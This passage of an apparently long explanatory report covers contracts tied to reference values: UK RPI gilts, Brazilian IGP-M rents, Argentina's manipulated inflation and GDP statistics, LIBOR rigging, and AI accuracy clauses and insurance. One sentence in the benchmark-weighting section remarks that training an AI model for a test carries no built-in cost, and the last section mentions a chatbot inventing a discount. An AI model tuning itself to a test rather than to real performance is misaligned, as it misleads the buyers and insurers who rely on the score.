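The government still sells RPI-linked gilts that mature after the reform. The UK Debt Management Office's *Offering Circular* (2026), dated 14 July, offers more of a gilt that matures in 2038. Phillips, in *Budget*, reported that an earlier government planned to move index-linked gilts gradually to CPIH, but HM Treasury's *Debt Management Report 2026-27* (2026) mentions only the RPI when discussing these bonds. The reform makes a separate CPIH gilt less necessary, and Treasury officials had argued in 2019 that the reform would avoid splitting the market in two. The reform may not settle the matter for good, because the Authority will have to decide whether the RPI should follow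 each later change to CPIH.

### An error that nobody corrected

On 5 June 2025 the ONS announced a mistake in its April inflation figures (ONS, 2025). The Department for Transport had supplied data that overstated the number of vehicles paying first-year rates of vehicle tax. The published RPI was 402.2 instead of 402.0, and annual RPI inflation was 4.5% instead of 4.4%. The ONS left the April figures as they were, in line with its revisions policy, and used the correct data from May onwards.

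The error raised any bond payment that depended on the April figure alone by about 0.05%, or £5 on £10,000 of indexed principal. It then dropped out of the calculation, much as the substitute for the missing US index did. Contracts that use 12-month changes were affected twice. The rate calculated from the published index was slightly too high in April 2025, and the rate a year later was slightly too low because it started from the inflated figure.

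Leaving a known error in the index can be reasonable because investors trade bonds at prices that depend on the latest figure. If the ONS had revised the April figure, someone would have had to work out who had overpaid whom, including investors who had since sold. Every payment would have been provisional until the chance of revision had passed. A government that gained from a downward revision would also have had a reason to press for one. When an error is small and could go in either direction, most holders probably benefit more from a final figure than from a corrected one.

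The US Treasury reaches the same result by ignoring later revisions to the CPI. In both countries the rule applies only to past values, so statisticians can still improve the method for future ones. The argument for finality is much weaker when an error is large or always goes in the same direction. The Carli formula raised the RPI year after year, so its effects would never have cancelled out.

### Taxes inside the index

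The April mistake concerned a tax that the UK government sets itself. When the government raises vehicle tax, or when council tax goes up, the RPI rises, and so does the amount the government owes on index-linked gilts.

France has sold inflation-linked bonds since 1998, using price indices that exclude tobacco. A 1991 public health law, known as the Évin law, had already barred linking wages and other payments to indices that include tobacco, so that higher cigarette taxes would not raise those payments. If tobacco made up 2% of household spending, a tax that raised its price by 10% would add about 0.2% to an index that included it. Because the bonds' indices exclude tobacco, raising or cutting the tax doesn't change what the French state owes on them. Smokers who hold the bonds get no protection against higher cigarette prices. Sales taxes on other goods still affect the index, so the exclusion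 removes only part of the state's influence over what it pays.

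## Tenants, retirees and pension schemes whose costs differ from the index

Other holders besides French smokers have costs that move differently from the index. People whose contracts name an index can lose heavily, as Brazilian tenants did in 2020 and 2021, even when the administrator calculates it correctly and publishes it on time.

### Brazilian rents and wholesale prices

Brazil's 1991 tenancy law provides for yearly rent increases but lets landlord and tenant choose the index. Most leases use the IGP-M, a general price index from the research and teaching institution Fundação Getulio Vargas (FGV). Producer prices make up 60% of the index, consumer prices 30% and construction costs 10%.

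The asset manager Opportunity (2020) explained why landlords liked the IGP-M's odd mixture of prices. FGV publishes the IGP-M on the second-to-last day of the month it describes, before the rent is due. The law also forbids tying rents to the exchange rate, but landlords could come close to doing so with the IGP-M, because its producer prices include commodities such as soybeans and iron ore, whose prices in Brazil follow the dollar.

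In 2020 the dollar and commodity prices both soared. Over the 12 months to November, the IGP-M rose 24.5%, while its own consumer-price component rose 4.4% and the rents within that component rose 2.9%. The usual measure of Brazilian inflation is a consumer price index called the IPCA. A bill in the Senado Federal, Brazil's upper house, set the two indices side by side for 2020, and O Popular's *Inflação do aluguel cede, mas acumula alta de 17,78% no ano* and the Brazilian government's *IPCA* table extend the comparison to 2021. For a rent of R$2,000 that the landlord adjusts each January, the results are:

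| | IGP-M | IPCA |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in 2020 | 23.14% | 4.52% |
| Rise in 2021 | 17.78% | about 10% |
| Rent from January 2021 | R$2,463 | R$2,090 |
| Rent from January 2022 | R$2,901 | about R$2,300 |

Tenants with a June anniversary had it worse, because the 12-month rise reached 37.04% in May 2021.

Few tenants had to accept such increases in full. The Rio Times (2021) reported that rents on new leases in São Paulo rose 3.12% between July 2020 and June 2021, while the IGP-M rose 35.75%. A tenant paying R$2,000 would have owed R$2,715 under the lease, while a similar flat nearby rented for about R$2,062. A landlord who insisted on the full increase risked an empty flat. Rents in signed contracts, which FGV also tracks, fell 0.61% in 2021, so many landlords must have given up most of the increase.

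The law firm Machado Meyer, in *What to expect from IVAR, new index for residential lease adjustment*, described replacing the IGP-M with the IPCA as a widely used solution. Members of Congress proposed bills to require the IPCA or limit increases, and tenants who went to court got mixed results. But The Rio Times' *Brazil Rental Inflation Index Hits Five-Year High on War* (2026) still described the IGP-M as governing most residential leases when energy costs pushed it up 2.73% in a single month.

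Landlords who did switch then had the opposite problem. Asking rents rose 9.44% in 2025, according to The Rio Times, against 4.26% for the IPCA, and the yearly rises since 2022 compound to 68%. An index of consumer prices suits a tenant whose wages follow those prices, but it doesn't track the rental market. FGV's index of signed contracts does, but it includes increases under existing leases, so if most leases named it, its past values would help to determine its future ones.

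Opportunity pointed out that the IGP-M and consumer prices tend to converge over long periods, but this does little to help a tenant who has to pay the higher rent now.

### Inflation household by household

Even an index of consumer prices fits individual consumers badly. In *Inflation at the household level*, Kaplan and Schulhofer-Wohl (2017) used records from about 50,000 American households that scanned the barcodes on their shopping between 2004 and 2013. They compared the prices each household paid in one quarter with the prices it paid a year later for products with the same barcodes, and weighted the changes by the household's original purchases. They included only households with at least five matching products.

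Household inflation rates at the 25th and 75th percentiles differed by 6.2 to 9.0 percentage points, depending on the date. In a year of 2% inflation, at least half of households had a rate above 5% or below −1%.

To find out why, Kaplan and Schulhofer-Wohl recalculated the rates as if everyone had paid the average price for each barcode. This removed almost two-thirds of the variance, so that share came from households paying different prices for identical goods. They then gave every product the average inflation of its category, such as canned fruit. This removed almost a third of the original variance, which came from the products households chose within each category. The remaining 7%, on average, came from how households divided their spending among categories. That share reached 30% in 2008, when food prices moved sharply relative to other prices.

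The national rate had a standard deviation of 1.9 points over time, and households' differences from it had one of 6.2. If the two are independent, the share of a household's variance that comes from its own differences is

6.2² ÷ (6.2² + 1.9²) = 91%,

and a fully indexed income would remove only the other 9%.

That figure probably overstates the problem. The data cover goods from shops, which are about 30% of household consumption, and leave out most housing and transport costs. If the remaining 70% rose at the same rate for everyone, the standard deviation of household differences would fall to about 0.3 × 6.2 = 1.9 points, equal to that of the national rate. But changes in rents and fuel bills also differ between households, so the true figure is probably higher than 1.9 points.

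Indexing also helps more over long periods. Kaplan and Schulhofer-Wohl estimated that any gap between a household's price level and the national one shrinks by about a fifth each year. In their model, the standard deviation of the accumulated difference grows from 6.2 points after one year to only about 13 after ten. Ten years of inflation at 2.6% raises prices by 29%, so a retiree is much better off with an indexed pension than with a fixed one.

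### Higher inflation for poorer households

Income and other household characteristics explained only 0.3% of the differences in inflation between households in Kaplan and Schulhofer-Wohl's data. Small average differences between groups can still add up, because the same groups tend to face higher inflation each year. Over nine years, prices rose 33% for households with incomes below $20,000 and 25% for those with incomes above $100,000.

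Jaravel (2020), in *Inflation Inequality*, reviewed evidence covering all household spending. Between 2004 and 2015, inflation averaged 2.20% a year for the poorest fifth of Americans and 1.86% for the richest fifth. This gap appeared when researchers divided spending into 256 categories, but about 80% of it disappeared when they used 22. Earlier studies that used broad categories had concluded that differences between groups were modest.

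Food stamps help poor US households buy food. Indexing them to the CPI for food raised the benefit by 23.19% over those years, while prices rose 31.44% for the households entitled to it. By the end, the benefit bought about 6% less than at the start.

Sangani (2026) found in *Cheapflation Cycles* that when costs rise, food companies tend to raise the prices of cheap and expensive versions of a product by the same number of cents. If coffee beans cost more and every packet goes up by 20 cents, a $2 packet rises 10% and a $5 packet 4%. Poorer households buy more of the cheap packets, so their grocery prices can rise faster. According to NBER's *When Input Prices Rise, Cheaper Varieties See Higher Inflation* (2026), grocery prices rose 2.4 percentage points more for the poorest fifth than for the richest between 2021 and 2023. Indices built from the official categories showed a difference of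 only 0.3 points.

Britain had the same pattern on a larger scale. Chen, Levell and O'Connell (2026), in *Measuring cost of living inequality during an inflation surge*, followed 19,030 households from the third quarter of 2021 to the third quarter of 2023. The cost of their original groceries rose 26% on average, with a standard deviation of 5.4 percentage points. It rose 7.5 percentage points more for the tenth of households that spent least than for the tenth that spent most. This pattern did not appear in earlier periods, so a study of calm years would have missed it.

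### A separate index for older Americans

US Social Security pensions rise with a price index for urban wage earners and clerical workers, most of whom have not retired. In 1987 Congress told the BLS to produce an index for older people, which now covers those aged 62 and over. According to the BLS's *R-CPI-E Homepage*, this index uses the same shops, products and prices as the general CPI and changes only the weights. It therefore misses senior discounts and the particular brands older people buy, and Kaplan and Schulhofer-Wohl's results suggest that such details matter more than the weights.

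From January 1985 to January 2024, the price index for older people rose 211% and the index now used for Social Security rose 188%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *A Hypothetical Social Security Cost-of-Living Adjustment* (2024). A pension linked to the older people's index throughout would have ended up 8% larger. The difference in a single year is small, and would have made the average retired worker's monthly benefit for January 2025 $1,985 instead of $1,976.

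Most of the gap between older people's inflation and the index used for Social Security comes from medical care, which takes up more of older people's budgets and used to rise quickly in price. Munnell (2021), in *What's the Best Way to Calculate Social Security's COLA?*, showed that the gap shrank from 0.38 percentage points a year before 2002 to 0.12 afterwards. Medical prices barely rose in the year to September 2021, and the older people's index would have raised retirees' benefits by 4.8% instead of the 5.9% they received.

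### Capped pensions and uncapped bonds

Many British employers' schemes pay pensions based on salary and years of service, and raise them with inflation up to a cap. LCP's *Inflation* (2022) notes that the increases required by law may be capped at 5% or 2.5%, depending on when the member earned the pension. Schemes often hold index-linked gilts against these promises, whose payments rise with inflation without a cap.

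Suppose a scheme owes pensions worth £100 million and holds £100 million of gilts linked to the same index. If inflation is 3%, a pension with a 5% cap and the gilts both grow by 3%, and the hedge works. If inflation is 10%, and interest rates stay the same, the results are

gilts: £110 million

pensions with a 5% cap: £105 million

pensions with a 2.5% cap: £102.5 million.

The scheme gains £5 million or £7.5 million at its members' expense. A £10,000 pension needs to rise to £11,000 to keep up with prices, but it rises only to £10,500 or £10,250. Later increases start from that lower figure, so the loss continues. XPS Pensions Group's *DB members could miss out on pension income due to inflation caps* (September 2022) estimated that a member could lose £25,000 of pension income.

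A scheme can also lose when prices fall, because the value of its index-linked gilts can fall while the pensions it owes usually cannot. If prices drop by 2%, gilts that started at £100 million are worth £98 million, but the scheme still owes £100 million in pensions.

MoneyWeek's *How inflation will hit your pension savings* describes the 5% cap on pension increases as irrelevant from the early 1990s until late 2021. A trustee using data from those years would have found an almost perfect correlation between capped pensions and inflation, but it broke down as soon as inflation rose well above the cap.

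### When a broad index is good enough

People who defend a broad index often argue that individual differences average out. This is true only for someone who bears the average. Split the basis as in the Kenyan livestock scheme, with D for the group's design error and σ² for the variance of each member's individual deviation. If these deviations are independent of D and of each other, the variance of the average basis for n members is

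Var(D) + σ²/n.

If σ is 6.2 points, as in the grocery data, the standard deviation of the individual part falls to 0.62 points for 100 households and 0.06 for 10,000. D stays the same however large the group is. A constant D adds nothing to the variance, but it still costs money, as the food-stamp shortfall cost millions of households at once. A Brazilian landlord with a thousand flats whose rents were tied to the IGP-M had the same mismatch on every flat, and a cap on pension increases applies to every member in the same year.

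Individual deviations are rarely quite independent either, since neighbours use the same shops. If every pair has a correlation of r, the variance of the individual part becomes σ²[r + (1 − r)/n] for n households. With r at only 0.05, its standard deviation stays above 1.4 points even with a million households.

A broad index is therefore good enough for an employer or government that wants to protect a large and varied group on average. Kaplan and Schulhofer-Wohl found that the average household's inflation closely followed the national rate. But a broad index is a poor fit for a group with unusual spending, and an individual retiree gets no benefit from the averaging. Members could share the differences between their costs and the index, but someone would have to check everyone's bills.

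### What a holder can do, and the cost

Pension schemes mostly use a partial hedge. Swaps that match capped increases exactly exist, but LGIM's *LPI-linked cashflows* calls them scarce and prohibitively expensive, so many schemes mix index-linked and fixed bonds. Take the scheme with a 5% cap again, and suppose that it expects inflation of either 2% or 10%. It would owe an increase of £2 million or £5 million. It can match both by putting £37.5 million in index-linked gilts and £62.5 million in fixed bonds that grow by 2%:

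at 2% inflation: £0.75 million + £1.25 million = £2 million

at 10% inflation: £3.75 million + £1.25 million = £5 million.

But if inflation is 5%, the mixture earns about £3.1 million and the scheme owes £5 million. The right mixture depends on how likely inflation is to reach the cap, so trustees have to keep revising it. Hymans Robertson's *DB Pensions checklist* warned that schemes that had last revised theirs in early 2020 probably had the wrong hedge.

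Adding a second index can reduce the errors of the first. A lease that averaged the IGP-M and the IPCA would have raised a R$2,000 rent to R$2,277 in January 2021 instead of R$2,463. The tenant would still have paid far more than consumer prices justified, and the landlord would have lost part of the dollar link he wanted. Two indices also give less protection than they seem to if they share the same data. The older Americans' index depends on the same price surveys as the CPI, so it has no value for October 2025 either, as FRED's *Research Consumer Price Index* shows.

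The parties can also agree to renegotiate if the index moves too far from some other measure. Such a clause is easy to add to a lease, but it makes future payments less certain, and a landlord may ask for a higher starting rent in return. The result of a renegotiation depends on who can more easily walk away. Brazilian tenants were in a strong position in 2021, when new leases were cheap, but their position became much weaker once asking rents began rising by 16% a year.

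## Argentina's statistics and LIBOR: reference values moved by the parties who paid on them

Parties to an indexed contract can sometimes influence the index, even when it is an official statistic or a market interest rate. The soldiers who held the Massachusetts notes had no such influence over the price of beef, nor did Brazilian landlords over the IGP-M. But in January 2007 the government of Argentina, which owed money on inflation-linked bonds, took direct control of INDEC, the office that calculated the country's price index. In the same period, traders at large banks were asking colleagues to adjust the figures behind LIBOR, an interest rate that determined payments on those banks' own contracts.

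### Official and independent inflation in Argentina

Argentine inflation passed 12% in 2006 despite subsidies and price controls. According to Alberto Cavallo's *Real Time Inflation Measurement* (2021), the government tried to identify the shops in the official price survey before it intervened in the statistics office. It then dismissed the people responsible for the index. Official annual inflation stayed below 9.7% during 2007, while expected inflation in surveys reached 30% by the end of the year. Private economists and provincial governments also found much higher rates. The government objected that their samples were small and unrepresentative, and in February 2011 it fined several economists and threatened them with jail if they kept publishing.

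Cavallo (2013), in *Online and Official Price Indexes*, measured inflation with a method that the Argentine government could not obstruct. From October 2007 to March 2011, his software recorded the price of every product on supermarket websites in five Latin American countries every day. He combined the price changes, mostly with official weights, and compared the results with official indices for the same kinds of goods. Average annual inflation in Chile was 3.00% online and 3.19% in the official data, and in Venezuela it was 27.43% and 29.38%. In Argentina it was 20.14% online but 8.38% in the official data. The close match elsewhere makes the Argentine result convincing, because a general fault in online prices should have appeared in the other countries too.

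Cavallo repeated the comparison with a second Argentine supermarket, whose customers were richer, and then with only the goods under price controls. Both times he found inflation far above the official rate. He also copied the basket of basic foods that INDEC used to measure extreme poverty. Its cost rose 91% at online prices and 31% in the official figures. When farmers blocked roads in March 2008, online food prices jumped but the official cost of the basket hardly changed. An index that rose each day by a third of the online rate came very close to the official one. Cavallo thought altering the final total, which only a few people saw, would have been easier than altering thousands of separate prices.

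Take a bond whose principal stood at 1,000 pesos in October 2007. By March 2011 the official supermarket index had risen 35% and the online one slightly more than 100%, so

principal at official inflation: 1,000 × 1.35 = 1,350 pesos

principal at online inflation: 1,000 × 2.00 = 2,000 pesos.

The state would have saved 650 pesos, about a third of what it owed. This estimate assumes that all prices rose as fast as supermarket prices, though supermarkets sold goods making up about 49% of the official basket. If the official figures were right for everything else, the state would still have saved about 315 pesos. A fallback for a missing index would not have helped the holder, because INDEC kept publishing a number every month.

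Cavallo thought the government had more likely wanted to hide what it expected to be a brief rise in inflation, and then found it hard to admit the truth, than to save money on its bonds. He considered those savings negligible next to the damage to the economy. The motive makes little difference to a bondholder, but checking whether the other party stands to gain from a contract is not enough, because a government can distort an index for political reasons and reduce its debt as a side effect.

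Argentina had also promised some creditors extra payments when economic growth was high. If statisticians use an understated inflation rate to calculate real output, they overstate growth. Cavallo's rough recalculation put annual growth at 0.5% in March 2011, against an official figure of about 10%. The state may therefore have overpaid these creditors while it underpaid the holders of its inflation-linked bonds.

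### The growth payment for 2013

Argentina issued the growth-linked securities in 2005 and 2010, when it exchanged defaulted bonds for new ones worth much less. Some creditors thought the economy would grow faster than the government's long-run forecast of 3% a year, so the government offered them a share of any extra growth. The securities' reference value was real gross domestic product (GDP), which values each year's output at the prices of a fixed base year, originally 1993. The contract included a table of expected GDP for every year to 2034. Holders received a payment for a year only if GDP was above the figure in the table and had grown faster than the table implied. Total payments could not exceed 48% of the securities' face value.

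The government had budgeted for a payment for 2013. In March 2014, INDEC changed the base year to 2004. Such a change alters the weights of different industries, and often what counts as output, so it can alter measured growth. Popplewell (2024), in the English Court of Appeal's judgment in *Palladian Partners LP & Ors v The Republic of Argentina & Anor*, cited 2008, when growth was 6.76% on the old base and 3.10% on the new one. Growth for 2013 was 2.93% on the new base, just below the 3.22% implied by the table, and the government announced that it owed nothing.

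The contract had a clause for a change of base year. Let T be the table's figure for a year, O that year's GDP in 1993 prices and N its GDP in the new prices. The clause replaces T with

T × N/O.

The dispute was about which year's N and O to use. Four investment funds said the fraction N/O had to be recalculated each year. GDP would then pass the first test if N > T × N/O, which simplifies to O > T. The same cancellation happens with growth rates, so a payment would fall due exactly when it would have on the old base. Argentina wanted to calculate the fraction once, from 2012 data, and apply it to all later years. That would raise every figure in the table by the same proportion and leave the required growth rates unchanged.

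A court later accepted a figure of 491.313 billion pesos for 2013 in 1993 prices, up 4.91% from 468.301 billion in 2012. The funds' reading therefore lowers the growth required on the new base to 1.0322 × 1.0293/1.0491 − 1, or about 1.3%.

| | Growth in 2013 | Growth required | Payment due? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old base year | 4.91% | 3.22% | Yes |
| New base year, Argentina's reading | 2.93% | 3.22% | No |
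| New base year, the funds' reading | 2.93% | about 1.3% | Yes |

In *Palladian Partners & Ors v The Republic of Argentina & Another*, Picken (2023) ruled for the funds in the High Court, holding that the words of the clause could not mean what Argentina claimed. Argentina objected that no sensible party would tie payments to 1993 methods until 2035, and that it might have to pay during a recession. No statistics office had ever kept an old series going for such a purpose. The funds replied that the table was in 1993 prices, so the fraction compared like with like, and that a single adjustment would let the debtor shift the target by choosing the base year. Picken found that the funds' reading was neither irrational nor absurd, and that Argentina's was only one of several arrangements the parties might have chosen instead.

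The funds also alleged that Argentina had produced the new figures in bad faith, but they had already won, so Picken did not rule on this. La Voz de San Justo's *El Gobierno intenta frenar un fallo de que la obliga a pagar* nevertheless reported that the court had found manipulation. There was a respectable reason to adopt a newer base year. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) had been demanding one since 2011 because it believed the old one overstated GDP, and experts for both sides agreed that a newer base usually gives a better estimate.

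Argentina's creditors won because their contract tied the test to the old method, whereas the owners of British index-linked gilts lost their case over a similar improvement because their bonds followed whatever the administrator published as the RPI. The disadvantage of the creditors' clause is that someone has to keep producing an obsolete statistic, in this case the debtor.

### Thirteen years of dispute

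The court awarded about €1.330 billion plus interest from December 2014, according to Brick Court Chambers' *Judgment against the Republic of Argentina for EUR 1.330 billion* (2023). The award covered all holders of the euro securities. The Court of Appeal dismissed Argentina's appeal in June 2024, and the UK Supreme Court refused to hear a further appeal, according to Buenos Aires Times' *Milei officials rage at opponents as UK court rules against Argentina*. Argentina won a parallel case in New York over about $500 million, according to El Cronista's *Cupón PBI*.

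In June 2023 Picken had also ordered Argentina to publish GDP in 1993 prices for every year from 2014, using a method as close as possible to the old one. INDEC published figures in 1993 prices in July 2024, but its figure for 2013 GDP was 429.202 billion pesos, more than 12% below the court's. Palladian Partners' *Application Notice* (2026) points out that this implies GDP shrank by 8.35% in 2013, when no such recession occurred. The funds allege that INDEC did not follow the old method, and want the court to order payments for at least 2017, 2021 and 2022. If they are right, Argentina again published a number that reduced its own debt, even though the court order was meant to prevent that.

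By March 2026 about €1.6 billion was outstanding, according to the *Statement from the Holders of Argentine EUR-denominated GDP Warrants* (2026) from Quinn Emanuel, the funds' lawyers. El Cronista's *Deuda* quoted an IMF document that described talks on a repayment schedule, but Argentina had also asked a US court not to recognise the London judgment. The dispute was still open in late June, according to Maza's *Tras cerrar el capítulo holdouts, el Gobierno queda frente a frente* (2026).

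### How one bank could move LIBOR

LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, was meant to measure what large banks paid to borrow from one another for short periods without collateral. Each day, a panel of banks was asked at what rate they could borrow just before 11 a.m. if they sought and accepted offers (the question is quoted in Mondaq's *UK Supreme Court Quashes LIBOR and EURIBOR Convictions*). A bank could answer without having borrowed anything that morning. The administrator discarded the highest and lowest quarters of the answers and averaged the rest. *Robust Benchmark Design* (Duffie and Dworczak, 2014) cites an estimate that contracts worth $200 trillion depended on LIBOR. The banks on the panel held many of these contracts.

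Discarding extreme answers looks like good protection against a dishonest one. Suppose that eight banks submit

2.00, 2.01, 2.02, 2.03, 2.04, 2.05, 2.06 and 2.07%.

Without the two lowest and two highest, the average is (2.02 + 2.03 + 2.04 + 2.05)/4 = 2.035%. Now the bank that submitted 2.05% submits 1.99% instead. The administrator discards that answer, but 2.01% moves into the middle group, and the average becomes

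(2.01 + 2.02 + 2.03 + 2.04)/4 = 2.025%.

The rate has fallen by 0.01 percentage points. On a three-month contract for $10 billion, that is worth $10 billion × 0.0001 × ¼ = $250,000 to whoever pays the rate. A simple average of all eight answers would have fallen by only 0.0075 points. Trimming limits the effect of larger lies, because an answer of 1.00% would still lower the trimmed average by 0.01 points but would lower the simple average by 0.13 points. If a second bank also cut its answer, from 2.04% to 1.99%, the trimmed average would drop by another 0.01 points.

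Investigators found that banks had deliberately misreported their rates. During the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, some submitted low figures to look more creditworthy. For many years banks also submitted figures that suited their trading positions. In December 2006, one trader wrote to a submitter that he "would like setting to be as low as possible". By February 2017 the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission alone had fined dealers $5.29 billion for manipulating LIBOR, its euro equivalent Euribor, and several other reference rates.

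### The Hayes and Palombo convictions

In 2015, an English jury convicted Tom Hayes, a former UBS trader, of conspiracy to defraud over LIBOR. In 2019, another jury convicted Carlo Palombo, formerly of Barclays, of the same offence over Euribor. The UK Supreme Court unanimously quashed both convictions on 23 July 2025 in *R (Respondent) v Hayes (Appellant); R (Respondent) v Palombo (Appellant)*.

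Hayes admitted asking submitters for figures that would help his trades, but said he had wanted only figures within the range at which the bank could really borrow. The trial judge told the jury that, as a matter of law, a submission influenced by trading advantage could not be genuine. The Supreme Court held that this was wrong. A bank's borrowing rate was a matter of opinion, so a submission was false only if it did not reflect the submitter's actual opinion, and the jury had to decide whether it did. Jurors could treat the trading motive as evidence of dishonesty, but the judge could not require them to. The directions in Palombo's trial were less open to criticism but contained the same basic error.

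The court said there was "ample evidence" on which a properly directed jury could have convicted Hayes. The Serious Fraud Office, the prosecutor, decided that a retrial would not be in the public interest. In an August update to its *Response to Supreme Court judgment* (2025), it added that the same circumstances could apply to five other people.

The ruling also exposes a weakness in LIBOR's design, which would have left banks room to choose a profitable answer even if every lie had been caught. In the example above, suppose the bank could honestly defend any figure from 2.01% to 2.05%. If it submits 2.01%, the middle four answers are again 2.01, 2.02, 2.03 and 2.04%, and LIBOR falls as far as it did with the false answer of 1.99%.

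### Rates based on trades

Regulators had phased LIBOR out by 2024, according to LexisNexis' *UK Supreme Court quashes Hayes and Palombo LIBOR/Euribor convictions for jury misdirection* (2025). Its main replacement in dollars is the Secured Overnight Financing Rate (SOFR), which the Federal Reserve Bank of New York calculates from actual overnight loans backed by US Treasury securities. These loans total well over $1 trillion a day, so one bank has far less influence on SOFR than a panel bank had on LIBOR.

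SOFR is usually lower than LIBOR was, because the loans it is based on are secured and last only one night. Switching old contracts to it without an adjustment would have moved money from lenders to borrowers. ISDA's fallback terms therefore added a fixed spread, equal to the median gap between the two rates over the five years to 5 March 2021. For three-month dollar LIBOR, the spread was 0.26161 percentage points, or $261,610 a year on a $100 million loan. Because it was calculated from past rates, the parties could no longer influence it.

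A fixed spread makes up for the usual gap between LIBOR and SOFR but not for changes in it. LIBOR tended to rise sharply when lenders worried about banks, while SOFR, which is based on loans backed by Treasury securities, is much less sensitive to such worries. If a bank's borrowing costs rise by one percentage point relative to SOFR, the bank loses $1 million a year on a $100 million loan that pays SOFR plus the fixed spread. Lenders accepted this basis risk in return for a rate that was much harder to manipulate.

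### How much weight to give each trade

Manipulating a rate based on trades costs money, because the trader has to buy above the fair price or sell below it. This loss can be small compared with the gain, and its size depends on how the administrator weights the trades. Training an AI model for a test has no such built-in loss.

Duffie and Dworczak studied an administrator who wants to estimate a true price from n trades, some of which may come from traders who gain by distorting the result. The administrator sees only the price X and size s of each trade, and publishes

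f(s₁)X₁ + … + f(sₙ)Xₙ,

where f(s) is the weight for a trade of size s. The aim is to choose f so as to minimise the average squared error, with no bias up or down.

The main idea follows from one trader's accounts. Suppose that a trader holds contracts that gain R for each unit rise in the published price. Buying s units at z above the fair price costs s × z. It raises the published price by f(s) × z, which brings in R × f(s) × z. Leaving aside the risk of punishment, manipulation pays if

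R × f(s) > s.

The size of the distortion, z, cancels out, so it doesn't affect whether manipulation is profitable. If all trades have equal weight, even a tiny trade can be enough to make a profit. Suppose there are 100 trades, and a trader who holds $10 billion of contracts buys $10,000 worth of the asset at 1% above its fair price. The trader overpays by $100, but the published price rises by 0.01% and the contracts gain $1 million. The best weighting scheme therefore gives almost no weight to very small trades.

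A trade's weight should rise with its size, but Duffie and Dworczak found that it should level off, so that all large trades count about equally. Otherwise the traders with the most to gain could dominate the result by making very large trades. In their examples, a weight that rose linearly up to some size and then stayed constant was close to optimal.

Such a cap gives traders a reason to split their orders. Ten trades of $10 million could have up to ten times the weight of a single trade of $100 million. If the administrator cannot detect or prevent splitting, the best linear method is the volume-weighted average price, in which each trade's weight is proportional to its size, so splitting a trade does not change its total weight. The published version, Duffie and Dworczak's *Robust benchmark design* (2021), also justifies this average by its resistance to a form of collusion.

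With a volume-weighted average, f(s) = s/V, where V is the total volume of trades. The condition for profitable manipulation then becomes

R > V.

If trades in the underlying market total $1 billion, the trader with $10 billion of contracts can buy $100 million at 1% above the fair price. This costs $1 million, raises the published price by 0.1% and brings in $10 million. In a $20 billion market, the same purchase would bring in only $500,000, so the trader would lose money. LIBOR was badly exposed to this kind of manipulation because banks made very few of the underlying loans compared with the contracts that depended on them. Basing LIBOR on those loans would therefore not have been enough, and a safer rate had to be based on a market with more trading.

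Duffie and Dworczak found that the most accurate weighting method usually allows some manipulation, because removing every incentive to manipulate could discard too much useful information. Their results cover only averages whose weights do not depend on the prices themselves. Medians, including the volume-weighted median used for SOFR, may resist manipulation better, but the results do not cover them.

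### The 2013 principles for administrators

The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), an association of market regulators, published 19 principles for benchmark administrators in July 2013. They require reference rates to be "anchored" in actual transactions or firm offers to trade, though an administrator may use expert judgment where trades are scarce. Administrators must also manage conflicts of interest, publish their methods, consult users about major changes and keep records for auditors. Banks that still submit figures need a code of conduct. These rules address the problem the Hayes case left open, because a bank can separate its traders from its submitters without anyone having to prove that a particular figure was dishonest.

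The principles leave out statistics that national authorities produce for public policy, such as inflation figures, so they would not have applied to INDEC.

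## Commercial AI contracts and insurance that name a performance score

Private companies have begun to write performance figures for AI systems into contracts. Since 2018, insurers have sold policies that pay when a system falls short of a stated accuracy. There is less evidence from ordinary purchases, because the contracts aren't public and the lawyers who describe them don't name the parties.

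### Accuracy clauses in purchases and company sales

AI vendors usually sell access by subscription and disclaim any promise of accurate output. In *Negotiating AI Provisions in Commercial and Technology Contracts*, Shelkey (2026), who leads the technology transactions practice at the law firm Morgan Lewis, reported that buyers increasingly refuse such terms when AI does important work. Shelkey was seeing more deals with performance benchmarks, accuracy thresholds and a duty to fix poor results, but gave no figures and no example of a contract that names a public AI benchmark.

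Other law firms offer advice, which is not evidence of what companies sign. Shumaker's *The AI Benchmark* recommends that a system pass agreed tests on the buyer's equipment before it goes live, and again after major updates. Wiggin (2025) prefers thresholds to one-off pass/fail tests, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. It also observes that service levels often cover the vendor's process, such as investigating faults promptly, instead of guaranteeing a result.

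Even a well-chosen threshold needs a large enough test. Suppose a vendor guarantees 95% accuracy and its system's true accuracy is 96%. In a random sample of 400 cases, the system will make 16 errors on average, and 21 or more would breach the guarantee. That happens about one time in eight. With 4,000 cases, the chance of a false breach is below 0.1%.

Performance scores may also affect the price of whole companies. In an earn-out, the buyer pays part of the price later, if the business meets agreed targets. Compute Law Blog's *Earnouts and milestone payments in AI company acquisitions* claims that AI deals increasingly use accuracy on a specific benchmark as a target, but the blog is anonymous and the post cites no deal that does so. Its closest example is Google's deal with the chatbot company Character.ai, which it says included payments for integration milestones and for performance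 targets such as re-employing the founders.

### Insurance that pays when accuracy falls

Performance insurance is better documented. The German reinsurer Munich Re issued its first such policy in 2018, for a fraud-detection model, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Munich Re uses a model's past results to estimate how likely the model is to underperform, and sets the premium accordingly. Carrier Management (2022) named one customer, TWAICE, whose software estimates the health of electric car batteries without manual testing. TWAICE guarantees its estimates to carmakers, and Munich Re backs the guarantee.

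In March 2026, The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads* described a policy from Munich Re and the Bermuda-based insurer Mosaic that covers losses of up to €15 million. The policy states a performance threshold, which differs for each client. A property valuation model might have to come within 10% of the final sale price, or a fraud detector might have to catch 98% of fraudulent transactions. The parties check whether the model met the threshold by comparing its predictions with what actually happened.

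Because this reference value comes from the client's own cases, it should have much less design error than a public test score. But someone has to record the outcomes, which Kenya's livestock insurance avoided. Sale prices are easy to find, but some frauds are never discovered. If a detector catches 950 of 1,000 frauds and the client later discovers only 15 of the 50 it missed, the measured rate is 950/965 = 98.4%, so the detector appears to meet a 98% guarantee although its true rate is 95%.

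Insurers at Lloyd's of London began covering chatbot errors in 2025 through a start-up called Armilla. Armilla's *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors* (2025), reprinted from the Financial Times, gives the example of a chatbot whose accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. The policy could then pay legal fees and damages. One mistake is not enough to trigger a payout. A tribunal had ordered Air Canada to honour a discount that its chatbot invented, and Armilla said its policy would have covered the loss only if the chatbot had performed worse than expected.

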